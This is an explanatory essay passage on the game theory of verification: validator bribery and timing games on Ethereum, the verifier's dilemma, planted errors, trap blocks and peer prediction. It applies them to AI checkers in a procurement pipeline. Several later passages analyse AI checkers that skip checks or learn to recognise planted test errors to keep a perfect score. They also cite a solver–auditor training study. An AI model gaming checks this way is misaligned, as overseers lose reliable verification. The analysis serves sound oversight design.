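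In 2024, *Analysing Attacks on Blockchain Systems* still classed paying validators for votes as a theoretical attack, but it has become easier since then. *Bribers, Bribers on The Chain, Is Resisting All in Vain?* (2025) presents bribery contracts for Ethereum, which are programs on the blockchain that pay validators to manipulate it. None of these attacks requires a validator to commit a slashable offence. An upgrade in March 2024 helped make the contracts practical by letting them check what validators had done.

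The purchasing department would face a similar problem if it paid several checkers for agreeing with one another. A supplier with an expired certificate could offer them the same bribe, provided the checkers valued the supplier's money.

### A threat about which votes will count

An attester earns the reward for a correct head vote only if the next proposer includes the vote. *Commitment Attacks on Ethereum's Reward Mechanism* (Sarenche, Tas and colleagues, 2024) shows how a proposer can use this power to push the latest block out of the chain. Before a slot begins, the proposer of the following slot tells the attesters to ignore the coming block and vote for its predecessor, and promises to leave out the votes of those who disobey.

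The attack succeeds if fewer than 40 per cent of the slot's attesters vote for the new block, because the proposer boost then outweighs their votes. In Pavloff and colleagues' model, proposers cannot make such a promise.

Let $r$ be the reward for a correct head vote.

| Result | Attester obeys the proposer | Attester votes for the new block |
|---|---|---|
| Attack succeeds | $r$ | $0$ |
| Attack fails | $0$ | $0$ |

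When the attack fails, attesters who obeyed miss the reward because they voted for the wrong block, and those who refused miss it because the proposer left out their votes, which then arrive too late. Obeying is therefore never worse than refusing and sometimes better, so everyone obeying is an equilibrium. Everyone refusing is also an equilibrium, because an attester earns nothing either way if all the others refuse.

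A proposer who will have another turn in a later epoch can eliminate the second equilibrium by threatening to leave out the same attesters' votes in that turn too. Each attester has a 1 in 32 chance of voting in the slot just before that turn. Obeying is therefore worth $r/32$ even if the attack fails, while disobeying is still worth nothing, so each attester does best to obey, no matter what the others do.

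One obstacle to the attack is that proposers earn a reward for every vote they include. Attesters therefore know that, once the votes are in, a proposer who cares about money would rather include them all than carry out a threat to exclude disobedient ones. The proposer can make the threat credible by depositing money in a contract that destroys it if the block contains a disobedient vote. Sarenche and colleagues estimate that a successful attack raises the proposer's income from the block by 0.0711 ether, or 56 per cent. Some of this comes from including more votes, and the rest from maximal extractable value (MEV), the money a proposer can make by choosing and ordering transactions.

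A longer version of the attack removes several blocks with a single threat. Suppose the chain ends in blocks X, Y and Z, and the attacker will be the proposer in slot 3. To remove Y and Z, it tells the proposer of slot 1 to build an empty block on X and the proposer of slot 2 to build another empty block on top of that. It also tells the attesters to vote for these blocks, and slot 2's proposer to include only votes that obey. The attacker itself threatens only to leave out of its slot 3 block any votes from slot 2 that disobey.

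Sarenche and colleagues use backward induction, which starts with the last players to act and works back to the first.

1. Slot 2's attesters can earn the head reward only if the attacker includes their votes, so they obey.
2. Slot 2's proposer can foresee this. An obedient block will get the attesters' votes and earn a reward, and any other block will get no votes and drop out of the chain. The proposer obeys.
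3. Slot 1's attesters can therefore expect slot 2's block to include only obedient votes. They obey too.
4. Slot 1's proposer can expect votes only for an obedient block, so it builds the empty block on X.

Y and Z drop out, and the attacker can collect their transactions. The result is a subgame-perfect equilibrium, meaning that each player's plan is best from every point at which the player might have to act, given what the others will do afterwards. This requirement is stricter than Nash equilibrium, and meeting it is usually a reason to take a prediction more seriously. But some outcomes in which the attack fails also meet it, and a pool with more than 40 per cent of the attesters could organise a refusal.

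The attack depends on one participant deciding whether another gets paid. Sarenche and colleagues propose to take that decision away from the next proposer and let the next slot's attesters certify which votes arrived on time. They prove that honest voting is then a subgame-perfect equilibrium under several assumptions, including that more than half of each slot's attesters don't collude.

### A barrier for longest-chain protocols

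Some deviations are inherent in the design of a whole family of protocols. *Formal Barriers to Longest-Chain Proof-of-Stake Protocols* (Brown-Cohen, Narayanan and colleagues, 2018) studies systems in which everyone is supposed to build on the chain with the highest score, usually the longest. A lottery based on the blockchain's own data picks the coin whose owner may add the next block. For any number $D$, either a coin's owner can predict $D$ blocks ahead whether it will win, or the result depends on something in the last $D$ blocks. Both cases allow a deviation, even if every message arrives instantly.

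If validators can predict when they will win the right to add a block, they can withhold blocks without risk. Suppose a validator knows that it will win at times 1, 3 and 4, and that another validator will win at time 2. It keeps its first block secret, so the other validator builds on the old end of the chain. At time 4 it publishes its three blocks together. They form a longer chain, so the other validator's block drops out of the chain. The first validator now has three blocks out of three, instead of the three out of four it would have had if it had been honest.

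If the lottery depends on recent blocks, each branch of a split chain has its own draw. A validator can enter both draws at no extra cost and publish its winning blocks on either branch. If it keeps its coins under separate keys and never publishes two blocks that would prove the deviation, it looks just like an honest validator with a slow connection, so a protocol that slashes only on proof cannot punish it.

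Whether these deviations pay depends on how the protocol distributes rewards. The barrier is compatible with the approximate equilibrium proved for Ouroboros, because that equilibrium allows a deviating validator to gain a little. It does not directly cover Ethereum, since Brown-Cohen and colleagues exclude Casper and GHOST, the two rules Ethereum's protocol derives from. But Ethereum's validators also learn their roles in advance, and a proposer needs that knowledge to threaten attesters before they vote.

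### The best time to publish a block

Pavloff and colleagues' result doesn't cover a proposer's choice of when to publish a block. Under Ethereum's specification, proposers are supposed to publish at the start of the slot. Attesters vote when they see a valid block, or after four seconds if none has arrived. A proposer has a reason to wait, because the MEV in the block rises as users keep sending transactions.

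*Time is Money* (Schwarz-Schilling, Saleh and colleagues, 2023) proves that in a simplified model, any moment in the slot can be the equilibrium time for publishing. If attesters vote only for blocks published at five seconds, for example, a proposer who publishes at another time gets no votes and no reward. An attester who alone breaks the rule disagrees with the majority and earns nothing. Everyone publishing at five seconds is therefore an equilibrium, and so is everyone publishing at zero. A proof that publishing on time is an equilibrium would give no reason to expect that equilibrium over the others.

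Attesters could in principle reject late blocks. *Let Leaders Play Games* (Rasheed M, Desai and Gujar, 2026) gives two reasons why they don't. Attesters can't tell a deliberate delay from a slow network, and an attester who rejects a late block that the others accept loses the reward.

### Do validators take the money?

Schwarz-Schilling and colleagues also measured how much proposers could gain by waiting. Most proposers auction the job of filling their block to specialist builders, who send bids through intermediaries called relays. The researchers used more than 150 million bids from one relay, covering almost 185,000 slots in March and April 2023. By comparing bids within each slot, they found that a block's value rose by about 0.0065 ether per second.

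A proposer could wait for some time at little risk, because blocks signed within the first two seconds of the slot still got nearly all the votes. Support fell steeply after that. Yet proposers were not waiting on purpose. They signed the median winning bid 774 milliseconds into the slot, and in a sample of 1,241 slots the signing process accounted for about three-quarters of the delay after a bid became available. Large companies such as Coinbase and Kraken signed later than others, probably because they used slower and more secure signing systems. Schwarz-Schilling and colleagues suggest that proposers either didn't know about the opportunity or felt bound by social norms.

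The gain from delaying blocks also depended on how many validators an operator ran. At the 2023 rate, delaying each block by two seconds would have earned a single validator proposing five blocks a year about 0.07 ether annually, or \$130 with ether at \$2,000. A company with 10,000 such validators would have earned about \$1.3 million.

By December 2023, Schwarz-Schilling and Neuder (2023) had warned in *Timing Games* that proposers could make money by waiting longer than others, and that "the honest strategy is not an equilibrium". Kiln, a company that runs validators, tested the idea on the live network. *Empirical analysis of the impact of block delays on the consensus layer*, by a Kiln author writing as mxs, describes delaying the company's blocks by different amounts in eight-hour periods.

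According to *On Attestations, Block Propagation, and Timing Games*, Kiln had gradually delayed its blocks until, in August 2024, it was publishing them 3 to 3.5 seconds into the slot. About 10 per cent of the slot's roughly 32,000 attesters then voted for the wrong block and lost the head reward, even though they had followed the rules. With a million validators, that reward is about 2,500 gwei per attester, so together they lost about 0.008 ether on each late block. At the 2023 rate, a three-second delay would have been worth about 0.02 ether to the proposer.

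Large operators can delay their blocks longer than small ones at the same risk of losing them. *On Proposer Timing Games and Economies of Scale* estimates that an operator with 30 per cent of all validators can wait 0.8 seconds longer than one with 5 per cent.

ethPandaOps' *Timing Games* (2026) looked for late proposers across the network from 13 to 20 January 2026. It took the median arrival time of each entity's blocks and calculated how many standard deviations this was from the average. Of 453 entities, 297 were faster than average, 138 were between zero and two standard deviations slower, and 18 were more than two slower, which put them in the "suspect" category.

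This is weaker evidence than the label suggests. If arrival times followed a normal distribution, about ten of the 453 would land in that category by chance. Of the roughly 60 entities that ethPandaOps lists as having enough blocks to matter, only two are in the category. The score is also relative, so if everyone started publishing two seconds later, nobody's score would change. Blocks can also be late unintentionally. beaconcha.in's *MEV Timing Games*, documentation from a website that tracks Ethereum's validators, notes that slow relays, distance and modest hardware can all delay a block past its 1.2-second threshold for a timing game. It treats only a consistent pattern of long delays, above about 2.6 seconds, as a reliable sign of intent.

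*Timing the Head in Ethereum PoS*, a September 2026 post on the Ethereum Research forum, reports experiments on the harm that late blocks can do. The experiments used Prysm, a program that validators run, and had hostile proposers publish close to the four-second deadline. Honest validators lost 15.06 per cent of their total rewards on average. The loss fell to 4.71 per cent under a reward rule that gave partial credit for votes naming a recent ancestor of the right block.

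A head vote earns about a quarter of an attestation's reward, so a loss of 15 per cent is equivalent to losing more than half of all head rewards. That makes the experiment closer to a worst case than to an ordinary week on Ethereum. One reply to the post objected that real proposers wouldn't delay that long, because they delay to get higher bids and would lose everything if their block dropped out of the chain. The researchers agreed that this is the usual motive, but pointed out that honest attesters lose their rewards whatever the motive.

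Several remedies would change the payoffs again. Rasheed M and colleagues propose two competing proposers per slot, with rewards that depend on how quickly their blocks spread. They prove that publishing immediately is an equilibrium if both proposers have equally good connections. *Timing Games in Responsive Consensus Protocols* (2025) proposes larger rewards for faster blocks. In the protocols it studies, which move on as soon as enough votes arrive, delays resemble a prisoner's dilemma. Each proposer gains from waiting, but if all wait, blocks and rewards come more slowly for everyone.

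The evidence includes no consistent measurement from 2023 to 2026, so we can't tell from it how far the whole network has moved. Validators left a profitable deviation largely unused at first, and at least one large operator later adopted it openly and pushed it close to the limit. *Let Leaders Play Games* reports delays of 2.5 to 3 seconds in practice. A model of validators as payoff-maximisers would have predicted their behaviour badly in 2023 but Kiln's rather well in 2024. In the meantime, people at the companies that run validators read about the opportunity, tested it and changed their software.

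## Why would a rational checker skip the check?

A checker can gain by doing less work, which is harder for others to see than a validator breaking a rule to gain from publishing late. On Ethereum the temptation is small, because checking an ordinary block takes very little computation. But checking an AI component's work can take as much work as doing it. For example, to confirm the analyst's claim about the safety certificate, the checker has to read the documents the analyst read.

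The problem is older than AI pipelines. *Data-Driven Model-Based Analysis of the Ethereum Verifier's Dilemma* (2020) traces it to Luu and colleagues, who called it the verifier's dilemma. They studied miners, the predecessors of validators. Miners earned nothing for verifying other people's blocks and lost time in the race to make their own.

### The verifier's dilemma as a theorem

Zhao, Chen and Zhou (2024), in *It Takes Two*, turn the dilemma into a theorem about a game in which a prover does some work and one or more verifiers report on it. The theorem has three conditions:

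1. A verifier's report is binary, for example "success" or "fail".
2. Checking honest work always gives "success".
3. Checking has a positive cost.

Under these conditions, no payment scheme has a pure-strategy Nash equilibrium (one in which nobody acts at random) where the prover and all the verifiers are honest.

To prove this, suppose there were such an equilibrium, and consider one verifier while everyone else is honest. The work is honest, so the check always gives "success", and the verifier reports "success" and bears the cost $c$ of checking. If it reports "success" without checking, everyone's reports are the same as before, so it receives the same payment and saves $c$. It gains by deviating, which contradicts the assumption of equilibrium.

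A larger reward for catching cheats doesn't help, because any bounded reward fails once nobody cheats. If a share $\varepsilon$ of the work is dishonest, a reward of $B$ per catch is worth $\varepsilon B$ per check, which falls below $c$ as $\varepsilon$ approaches zero. *Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security* (2024) makes the same point about verifying how someone trained a machine-learning model.

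### An equilibrium with some cheating

The theorem doesn't rule out equilibria in which players act at random. In *Incentive Schemes for Rollup Validators*, Mamageishvili and Felten (2023) derive one for rollups, which process transactions outside the main blockchain and post only the results to it. One player posts a claim about the result, and another can check it at cost $c$. A claimant caught lying forfeits a deposit $B$ to the checker. If a lie goes undetected, the claimant gains $U$ and the checker loses $P$.

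| | Claim is false | Claim is true |
|---|---|---|
| Checker checks | Checker $B-c$, claimant $-B$ | Checker $-c$, claimant $0$ |
| Checker skips | Checker $-P$, claimant $U$ | Both $0$ |

If the checker always checked, the claimant would never lie, and then the checker would stop checking. So both must randomise, and each must make the other indifferent. If claims are false with probability $\pi$, checking earns $\pi B-c$ and skipping earns $-\pi P$. These are equal when

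$$\pi=\frac{c}{B+P}.$$

If the checker checks with probability $\alpha$, lying earns $(1-\alpha)U-\alpha B$ and telling the truth earns nothing, so $\alpha=U/(U+B)$.

In an example by Mamageishvili and Felten, a check costs \$1 and a successful lie earns the claimant \$1 billion. A checker who catches a lie wins the claimant's \$1 million deposit, and one who misses it loses \$100,000. About one claim in 1.1 million is false, and the checker examines 99.9 per cent of all claims. Raising the deposit to \$10 million would make lies nine times rarer, but the share of unchecked claims would rise from 0.1 to 1 per cent, and slightly more lies would get through. The bigger reward makes the checker less diligent because the claimant also responds to it.

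Adding checkers doesn't help either. With 12 of them, each checks only 44 per cent of the time. The chance that nobody checks is still 0.1 per cent, but false claims become almost six times as common.

The remaining cheating matters when the stakes are small. Zhang and Wang (2024), in *Proof of Sampling*, apply a similar calculation to opML, a system in which servers run AI models for users and anyone may check and challenge a result. A server that cheats saves only the cost $c$ of running the model. If it is paid $1.2c$ for honest work and fined $150c$ when caught, and a checker who catches it nets $100c$, it cheats in about 1 per cent of cases. The checker looks at only 0.66 per cent of results, so nearly all the cheating succeeds. A user who makes 50 requests a day gets a fraudulent answer about every two days.

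### Planted errors

A claimant who wants to make money won't lie often enough to keep the checker checking, but Mamageishvili and Felten note that the protocol's designer could plant false claims. Suppose a share $f$ of the claims contain a planted error and the rest are correct. The checker earns $B$ for each planted error it catches and pays $P$ for each one it misses.

- Checking earns $fB-c$ on average.
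- Passing everything unchecked earns $-fP$.

Checking is at least as good when $fB-c\ge -fP$, or

$$f(B+P)\ge c.$$

If $c=1$ and one item in 20 has an error, the reward and penalty must add up to at least 20. The split between them doesn't affect this condition.

A real check may miss errors. In a worked example by Zhao and colleagues, each verifier re-runs half the stages of a training run, so it finds a given planted error with probability one-half. If a check finds a planted error with probability $d$, checking earns $f\big(dB-(1-d)P\big)-c$, because a verifier that checks still pays the penalty when it misses the error. The condition becomes $fd(B+P)\ge c$.

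| Share of items with a planted error | $B+P$ needed if checks find every error | $B+P$ needed if checks find half |
|---|---|---|
| 5 per cent | 20 | 40 |
| 1 per cent | 100 | 200 |
| 0.1 per cent | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| None | No sum is enough | No sum is enough |

The condition makes checking better than skipping, but it doesn't ensure that the checker gains by taking part, which is the participation constraint. With $f=0.05$, $d=0.5$ and a reward and penalty of 20 each, a diligent checker's rewards and penalties cancel out on average, so it loses the 1 it spends on checking each item. It needs a fee of at least 1 per item to take part.

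A checker could also report "fail" every time and collect every reward without reading anything. *How to verify computation with a rational network* (2016), an early proposal for Ethereum, therefore combines rewards for finding errors with penalties for false alarms. In the example with perfect detection, the penalty must be at least $c/(1-f)$, or about 1.05. If checks find only half the errors and $B+P$ is 40, the penalty must be at least about 2.1.

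If a protocol tests one validator at a time, adding validators means each is tested less often. *Looking for Attention* (Lee, 2025) proposes a test for rollups in which the protocol occasionally picks one of $N$ validators at random and fines it if it can't answer a question about the latest result. If a test occurs with probability $t$ in each period, the fine is $P$, and staying attentive costs $c$ per period, then staying attentive pays when $c\le tP/N$. Lee takes $c$ to be about 14 cents per ten-minute period, or \$600 a month. With ten validators and a fine of \$498, a test in 0.28 per cent of periods is enough, so each validator is tested about once every 25 days. With 100 validators, the tests would have to be ten times as frequent, or the fine ten times as large.

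### Running the work again

Lee's test doesn't plant anything false. It asks for two numbers that only someone who has processed the transactions would know, so a bare "success" isn't an acceptable answer. Zhang and Wang's Proof of Sampling gets round the theorem in the same way. In its version for AI models it works like this:

1. A randomly chosen server runs the model on a user's input and returns the answer.
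2. With probability $p$, the protocol has another randomly chosen server run the same model on the same input.
3. If the answers match, each server receives $R$. If they don't, the network votes on who was dishonest, and that server pays $S$.

The second server can't save effort by agreeing, because it has to produce the answer itself. The first server saves $c$ by cheating. It gets caught if there is a second run and the second server isn't an accomplice. If accomplices make up a share $a$ of the network, this happens with probability $p(1-a)$ and costs the cheat $R+S$. Honesty therefore pays when

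$$p>\frac{c}{(1-a)(R+S)}.$$

In Zhang and Wang's model, with $R=1.2c$, $S=150c$ and $a=0.1$, running 0.735 per cent of requests a second time is enough to make all servers being honest the only equilibrium.

Without accomplices, the required rate in Proof of Sampling would be 0.66 per cent, exactly how often the checker checks in the paper's opML example. Almost the same amount of checking prevents all the cheating in Proof of Sampling but hardly any in opML, because the opML checker decides when to check and needs some cheating to make it worthwhile. The Proof of Sampling protocol makes that decision itself and pays for the second run whether or not anybody cheats.

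The result depends on strong assumptions. The colluding share must have a known limit, and two servers that aren't colluding must never give the same wrong answer. Honest servers must also produce identical outputs. Zhang and Wang arrange this by giving both servers the same random seed and standardising the arithmetic. *VeriLLM* (2025) considers exact verification infeasible because different hardware rounds numbers differently. In its scheme, verifiers submit samples of the model's internal values with their verdict, and the comparison allows small differences. It estimates that verification costs about 1 per cent as much as running the model.

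Both schemes show whether a server ran the model it was supposed to run. They would protect the purchasing department from a developer who secretly substitutes a cheaper analyst. But if the right analyst misreads the certificate, a second run with the same seed will repeat the mistake, and the answers will match. Using another developer's analyst for the second run wouldn't fit the scheme either, because two honest analysts may word their answers differently or give different confidences.

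### Byzantine, altruistic and rational players

The checkers discussed so far all seek profit. *BAR Nash Equilibrium and Application to Blockchain Design* (Reynouard, Laraki and Gorelkina, 2024) models these rational players, who maximise their payoff, alongside two other types that computer scientists allow for when designing networks. Byzantine players may do anything, whether through malice or malfunction. Altruistic players always follow the protocol, and include those who can't change the code.

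Let $F$, $G$ and $H$ be the sets of Byzantine, rational and altruistic players. In a BAR Nash equilibrium, each rational player $i$ chooses

$$s_i^*\in\arg\max_{s_i}\ \min_{s_F}\ u_i\big(s_F,\,s_i,\,s^*_{G\setminus\{i\}},\,s_H\big).$$

That is, the strategy is best for player $i$ when the Byzantine players do as much harm as they can, the altruists follow the protocol, and the other rational players keep to their own strategies. An equilibrium is locally stable if it still holds after small changes in the numbers of Byzantine and rational players. It is globally stable if it holds for any numbers of them up to stated limits, so the designer doesn't need to know how many there are.

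Reynouard and colleagues apply this to a blockchain in which one player proposes a block and the others endorse it. In an example with 100 players, 67 must endorse a block for it to enter the chain. Endorsing an accepted block earns 10, and checking a block costs 1. If an invalid block gets in, everyone suffers a large loss. When most players are altruists, invalid blocks fail anyway, so a rational player who endorses every block unchecked earns the same rewards as one who checks, and saves the cost of checking.

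Suppose the protocol fines players 1,000 for endorsing an invalid block, even if the block fails. The fine makes checking worthwhile if at least one block in 1,000 is invalid. A single Byzantine player among the 100 is enough to make honest checking locally stable, since it will propose an invalid block whenever its turn comes. Without any Byzantine players, all blocks are valid, nobody pays a fine, and rational players go back to endorsing blocks without checking them.

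Reynouard and colleagues therefore add trap blocks. A secret lottery occasionally gives a proposer the right to propose an invalid block. The proposer later reveals the proof of this right and collects the usual reward, and anyone who endorsed the block pays the fine. Honest checking becomes globally stable if the share of trap blocks exceeds

$$\frac{r+c}{P},$$

where $r$ is the reward for endorsing and $P$ is the fine. In the example this is 1.1 per cent. The reward appears in the formula because a blind endorser might also earn $r$ on an invalid block that gets accepted. If invalid blocks always fail, the condition reduces to $fP\ge c$, which is the rule for planted errors without a reward for catches.

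The guarantee holds only while Byzantine players are too few to stop valid blocks by withholding endorsements, which in the example means at most 33. If altruists are too few to approve blocks by themselves, there is also an equilibrium in which nobody checks or endorses anything, because nobody expects a block to pass. Rational players might also form a group in which one member checks for the rest. Paying part of the fine to whoever reports an offence would tempt members to betray the group, but Reynouard and colleagues leave open whether this works when the same players meet repeatedly.

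### Where a learned checker fits

A trained checker with fixed weights can't rewrite its own code. If it reads every document carefully because of its training, it behaves like an altruist. If it tends to write "pass" whenever a document is long, it is faulty, which puts it with the Byzantine players even though it has no malicious intent. A payment it has no information about won't change either habit. The same checker may be careful with short documents and careless with long ones, but the model of Reynouard and colleagues puts each player in one category.

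It looks more like a rational player while a developer is still training it and the payment is part of the training signal. Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, analyse a model that solves problems and another that audits it. By an incentive they mean only that training makes a behaviour more likely, not that the model reasons about rewards. Their game has no pure equilibrium under ordinary conditions. In the mixed one, the auditor audits with probability

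$$\frac{\Omega}{r_A-r_M},$$

where $\Omega$ is the solver's gain from misbehaving and $r_A-r_M$ is what it loses when an audit catches it. If the gain is 1, raising the loss from 4 to 10 cuts auditing from 25 to 10 per cent of cases. This is the effect Mamageishvili and Felten found with larger deposits.

Agarwal and colleagues then trained two copies of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a small coding model. One copy, the solver, wrote a program or abstained, and the other, the auditor, wrote a test meant to expose a bug or abstained. The share of problems with a wrong program fell from 61.9 to 28.6 per cent when an algorithm kept adjusting the rewards, but stayed at about 60 per cent when the rewards were fixed. They trained each version only once. The result shows that the choice of rewards can change what a pair of models learns. It is weak evidence that a trained checker learns to skip checks as the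 theorem predicts, because it measures the solver's mistakes and not how often the auditor skipped its work.

In a pipeline with a single checker, whether that checker is faulty (Byzantine) matters more than how much it is paid. Global stability requires enough non-Byzantine players to reach the quorum, and if the only checker is faulty, there are none. With three checkers and a quorum of two, the pipeline could tolerate one faulty checker, provided the others don't have the same fault.

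### The purchasing department's checker

Suppose for now that the checker responds to payment as a rational player would. Reading the documents costs 20 cents per claim, and the department alters one claim in 20 so that it contradicts them. The reward and penalty must then add up to at least \$4. The department's job is easier than a blockchain's because it can plant the errors itself, without a secret lottery, and it knows the right answer to each test immediately. It only has to make sure that nobody acts on an altered claim.

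Unlike the honest prover in the theorem, an honest analyst still makes mistakes, so checking honest work doesn't always give "pass". These genuine errors can partly replace planted ones as a reason to check, but they affect the payment only if the department discovers them. If 4 per cent of claims are wrong and the department discovers one in ten of these errors, the discovered errors add only 0.4 percentage points to the 5 per cent it plants.

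The more serious risk is that the checker learns to recognise the planted errors. Perhaps the department always changes the expiry date, or uses the same few documents again and again. Suppose the checker can spot a share $g$ of the planted errors at a glance, at no cost, and passes everything else. It earns $f\big(gB-(1-g)P\big)$, so a full check that finds every error is worthwhile only if

$$f(1-g)(B+P)\ge c.$$

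If it recognises 80 per cent of them, the reward and penalty must add up to \$20 instead of \$4. If it recognises all of them, no sum is enough. The checker would then have a perfect score in the department's records, even if it had never caught a genuine error.

Planting mistakes that the analyst has made before would make the tests harder to recognise. Mamageishvili and Felten have a more thorough solution for computations. A validator must respond to some claims and stay silent on others, and it can tell which only by computing the result, so it can't save its effort for the tests. The department could borrow part of this idea by requiring every verdict to include the certificate's number and the sentence that gives its expiry date, which a checker couldn't supply without opening the file. But a checker could open the file and copy out both correctly without noticing that the certificate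 was for a different factory.

When nobody can afford to establish which verdicts are right, Zhao and colleagues combine planted errors with peer prediction.

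## How can honest reports be paid for when nobody observes the truth?

The simplest form of peer prediction pays for agreement, which is roughly how Ethereum scores attestations. Suppose the purchasing department has two checkers examine every claim and pays each of them 1 if their verdicts match and nothing if they don't.

### When agreement rewards the wrong verdict

Suppose 10 per cent of the analyst's outputs contain a defect, and each checker judges correctly 80 per cent of the time, with errors that are independent given the truth. A checker then sees a defect in $0.1\times0.8+0.9\times0.2=26$ per cent of outputs, and both see one in $0.1\times0.8^2+0.9\times0.2^2=10$ per cent. After seeing a defect, a checker expects its peer to report one with probability $0.10/0.26=0.385$. It does better to say "pass", which matches its peer with probability 0.615.

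The checker's reasoning is sound because defects are so rare that 69 per cent of the defects it thinks it sees are false alarms, and its peer probably won't repeat the mistake. With a defect rate of 10 per cent, paying for agreement rewards honesty only if the checkers are right more than 90 per cent of the time, which is how often a checker would be right by passing everything. Paying for agreement also gives the checkers no reason to read the claims. If its peer is honest, a checker that passes every claim unread matches it 74 per cent of the time, compared with 68 per cent for one that reads carefully and reports what it sees.

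According to *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (2025), rewarding plain agreement requires "self-dominating" observations, where whatever a participant sees is also what its peer most probably saw. Attestation usually meets this condition, because validators who run the standard software and receive messages on time see the same block. The condition is less certain to hold when a block arrives late and an attester who received it in time has to guess whether the others did.

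### Paying more for rare reports

One solution is to divide the payment for a match by how common the report is. A match on "defect" then pays $1/0.26$, or 3.85, and a match on "pass" pays $1/0.74$, or 1.35.

| The checker sees | Plain agreement, says "defect" | Plain agreement, says "pass" | Divided payment, says "defect" | Divided payment, says "pass" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A defect | 0.385 | 0.615 | 1.48 | 0.83 |
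| No defect | 0.216 | 0.784 | 0.83 | 1.06 |

Honesty now pays more in both rows. To see when this works in general, write $P(j\mid i)$ for the probability that the peer sees $j$ when the checker sees $i$. A checker that sees $i$ and reports $j$ expects

$$\frac{P(j\mid i)}{P(j)}=\frac{P(i,j)}{P(i)\,P(j)}=\frac{P(i\mid j)}{P(i)},$$

and an honest one expects $P(i\mid i)/P(i)$. Honesty is therefore better if $P(i\mid i)>P(i\mid j)$, which says that seeing something yourself makes it more likely that your peer saw it too. This "self-prediction" condition is much easier to meet than self-domination. In the example, a checker that sees a defect thinks it unlikely that its peer saw one (0.385), but more likely than it would think after seeing none (0.216).

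Careful checking also earns more than reporting blindly if the peer is honest. An honest check then earns 1.17 on average, while a blind "pass" or "defect" earns 1. If a check costs 20 cents, the department has to multiply the payments by at least \$1.19 for the extra earnings to cover that cost.

But both checkers could stop reading and say "defect" every time, which would earn each 3.85 per claim. If they always said "pass", each would earn 1.35, still more than honest checkers do. Neither checker would gain by changing its report alone, so both arrangements are equilibria. Economists call them uninformative equilibria, because the reports don't depend on what anyone saw.

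*Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues, 2016) cites a result by Radu Jurca and Boi Faltings about schemes in which two people each give a yes-or-no report on a single task. If honesty is an equilibrium of any such scheme, the scheme also has an uninformative equilibrium that pays more. One way to avoid this is to estimate how common each report is from the reports of a large population. If everyone then says "defect", the estimated frequency of "defect" is 1 and a match pays only 1, less than the 1.17 for honesty.

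### Scoring the forecast behind a report

*Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2005) gave peer prediction its name and used a proper scoring rule. Each participant reports only what it saw. The designer calculates what someone who saw that should expect another participant to report, then scores this forecast against the other participant's actual report.

In the example, a report of "defect" is treated as a forecast that the peer will say "defect" with probability 0.385, and a report of "pass" as a forecast of 0.216. Suppose the payment is 1 minus the square of the forecast's error. A checker that has seen a defect expects a payment of 0.763 for reporting "defect" and 0.735 for reporting "pass". A checker that has seen no defect expects 0.831 for reporting "pass" and 0.802 for reporting "defect". In both cases, lying lowers the expected payment by the square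 of the gap between the two forecasts, $0.168^2\approx0.028$.

These differences are small, but Miller and colleagues point out that the designer can scale up the payments to make effort worthwhile. Here an honest check earns only 0.0074 more than a blind "pass", so a 20-cent check requires multiplying the payments by about \$27. (Subtracting a fixed amount from every payment would keep the cost down without changing the incentives.)

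The scheme needs a common prior that the designer also knows, because the designer computes the forecasts from the defect rate and the checkers' accuracy. If a checker believes that only 1 per cent of outputs have defects, then after seeing a defect it expects its peer to report one with probability 0.22. This is very close to the forecast for "pass", so the checker reports "pass". In this example, any checker that puts the defect rate below about 4.8 per cent does better by reporting "pass" when it sees a defect. Dividing by the frequency of reports lowers this limit to 2.7 per cent.

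Prelec (2004), in *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data*, removed the need for the designer to know the prior. *Learning and Strongly Truthful Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (2020) describes this as the first "detail-free" scheme. Each respondent gives an answer and also predicts how common each answer will be among the others. An answer scores well if it turns out to be more common than the respondents collectively predicted:

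$$\text{score for answer }k=\log\frac{\text{share who gave answer }k}{\text{geometric mean of the predicted shares for }k}.$$

The respondents earn a separate score for the accuracy of their predictions.

In a large group of checkers with the same 80 per cent accuracy, 80 per cent report a defect when an output has one, but the average prediction is that only 34 per cent will. When the output has no defect, 20 per cent report one and the average prediction is 24 per cent. So "defect" is more common than predicted exactly when there is a defect. A checker that sees a defect scores 0.13 on average by reporting it and −0.31 by saying "pass", even though it expects most of the others to say "pass".

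Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013), in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, object that the guarantee needs the number of respondents per question to grow without limit, which is too expensive when each answer takes work. They add that a later version for small groups has the old weakness that everybody can earn the highest possible reward by giving the same answer. Shnayder and colleagues object, more practically, that people are bad at reasoning about probabilities. Asking a language model for a probability is easy, but the answer helps only if the model's probabilities are reasonably accurate.

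### Using several tasks to detect blind agreement

On a single claim, two checkers who agree because they both read the documents look the same as two who agree because they always say "pass". Dasgupta and Ghosh tell them apart by comparing reports on different claims. The simplest version works like this:

1. Two checkers report on the same claim, and each earns 1 if they agree.
2. The designer takes the first checker's report on a second claim and the second checker's report on a third claim.
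3. If these two unrelated reports agree, each checker loses 1.

The deduction removes whatever agreement would have arisen by chance. Two checkers who always say "pass" agree on the shared claim and also on the unrelated ones, so they earn nothing. Honest checkers in the example agree on 68 per cent of shared claims, and by chance on $0.26^2+0.74^2=61.5$ per cent of unrelated ones, so they earn 0.065 per claim. (Dasgupta and Ghosh's closed formula gives half of this because it omits a factor of 2, which doesn't affect their result.)

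Each report counts once towards the reward and once towards the deduction, so the checker's expected payment is the probability of a match minus the usual frequency of that report. A checker who sees a defect can expect $0.385-0.26=0.125$ for reporting it and $0.615-0.74=-0.125$ for reporting "pass". The department can make these payments without knowing the defect rate or the checkers' accuracy. It only has to scale them up, to about \$3.09 per match if a check costs 20 cents.

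Dasgupta and Ghosh treat effort as a choice. A checker is right half the time with no effort, and with full effort it reaches a maximum accuracy that can differ between checkers. They prove that full effort followed by honest reporting is an equilibrium, and that no other equilibrium pays anyone more. It is essentially the only equilibrium if each task has even a small chance of including a trusted participant who reports honestly and is right more than half the time.

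The proof assumes that the tasks look alike beforehand, and that the checkers don't know which of their claims are shared. The department would have to mix the claims well and keep the checkers from seeing each other's work. It would also have to separate routine renewals from unusual certificates, because a checker that can tell them apart has different expectations for each.

### More than two verdicts

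Shnayder and colleagues study tasks with more than two possible answers, for which they use a table of correlations. For each pair of answers $i$ and $j$,

$$\Delta_{ij}=P(i,j)-P(i)\,P(j),$$

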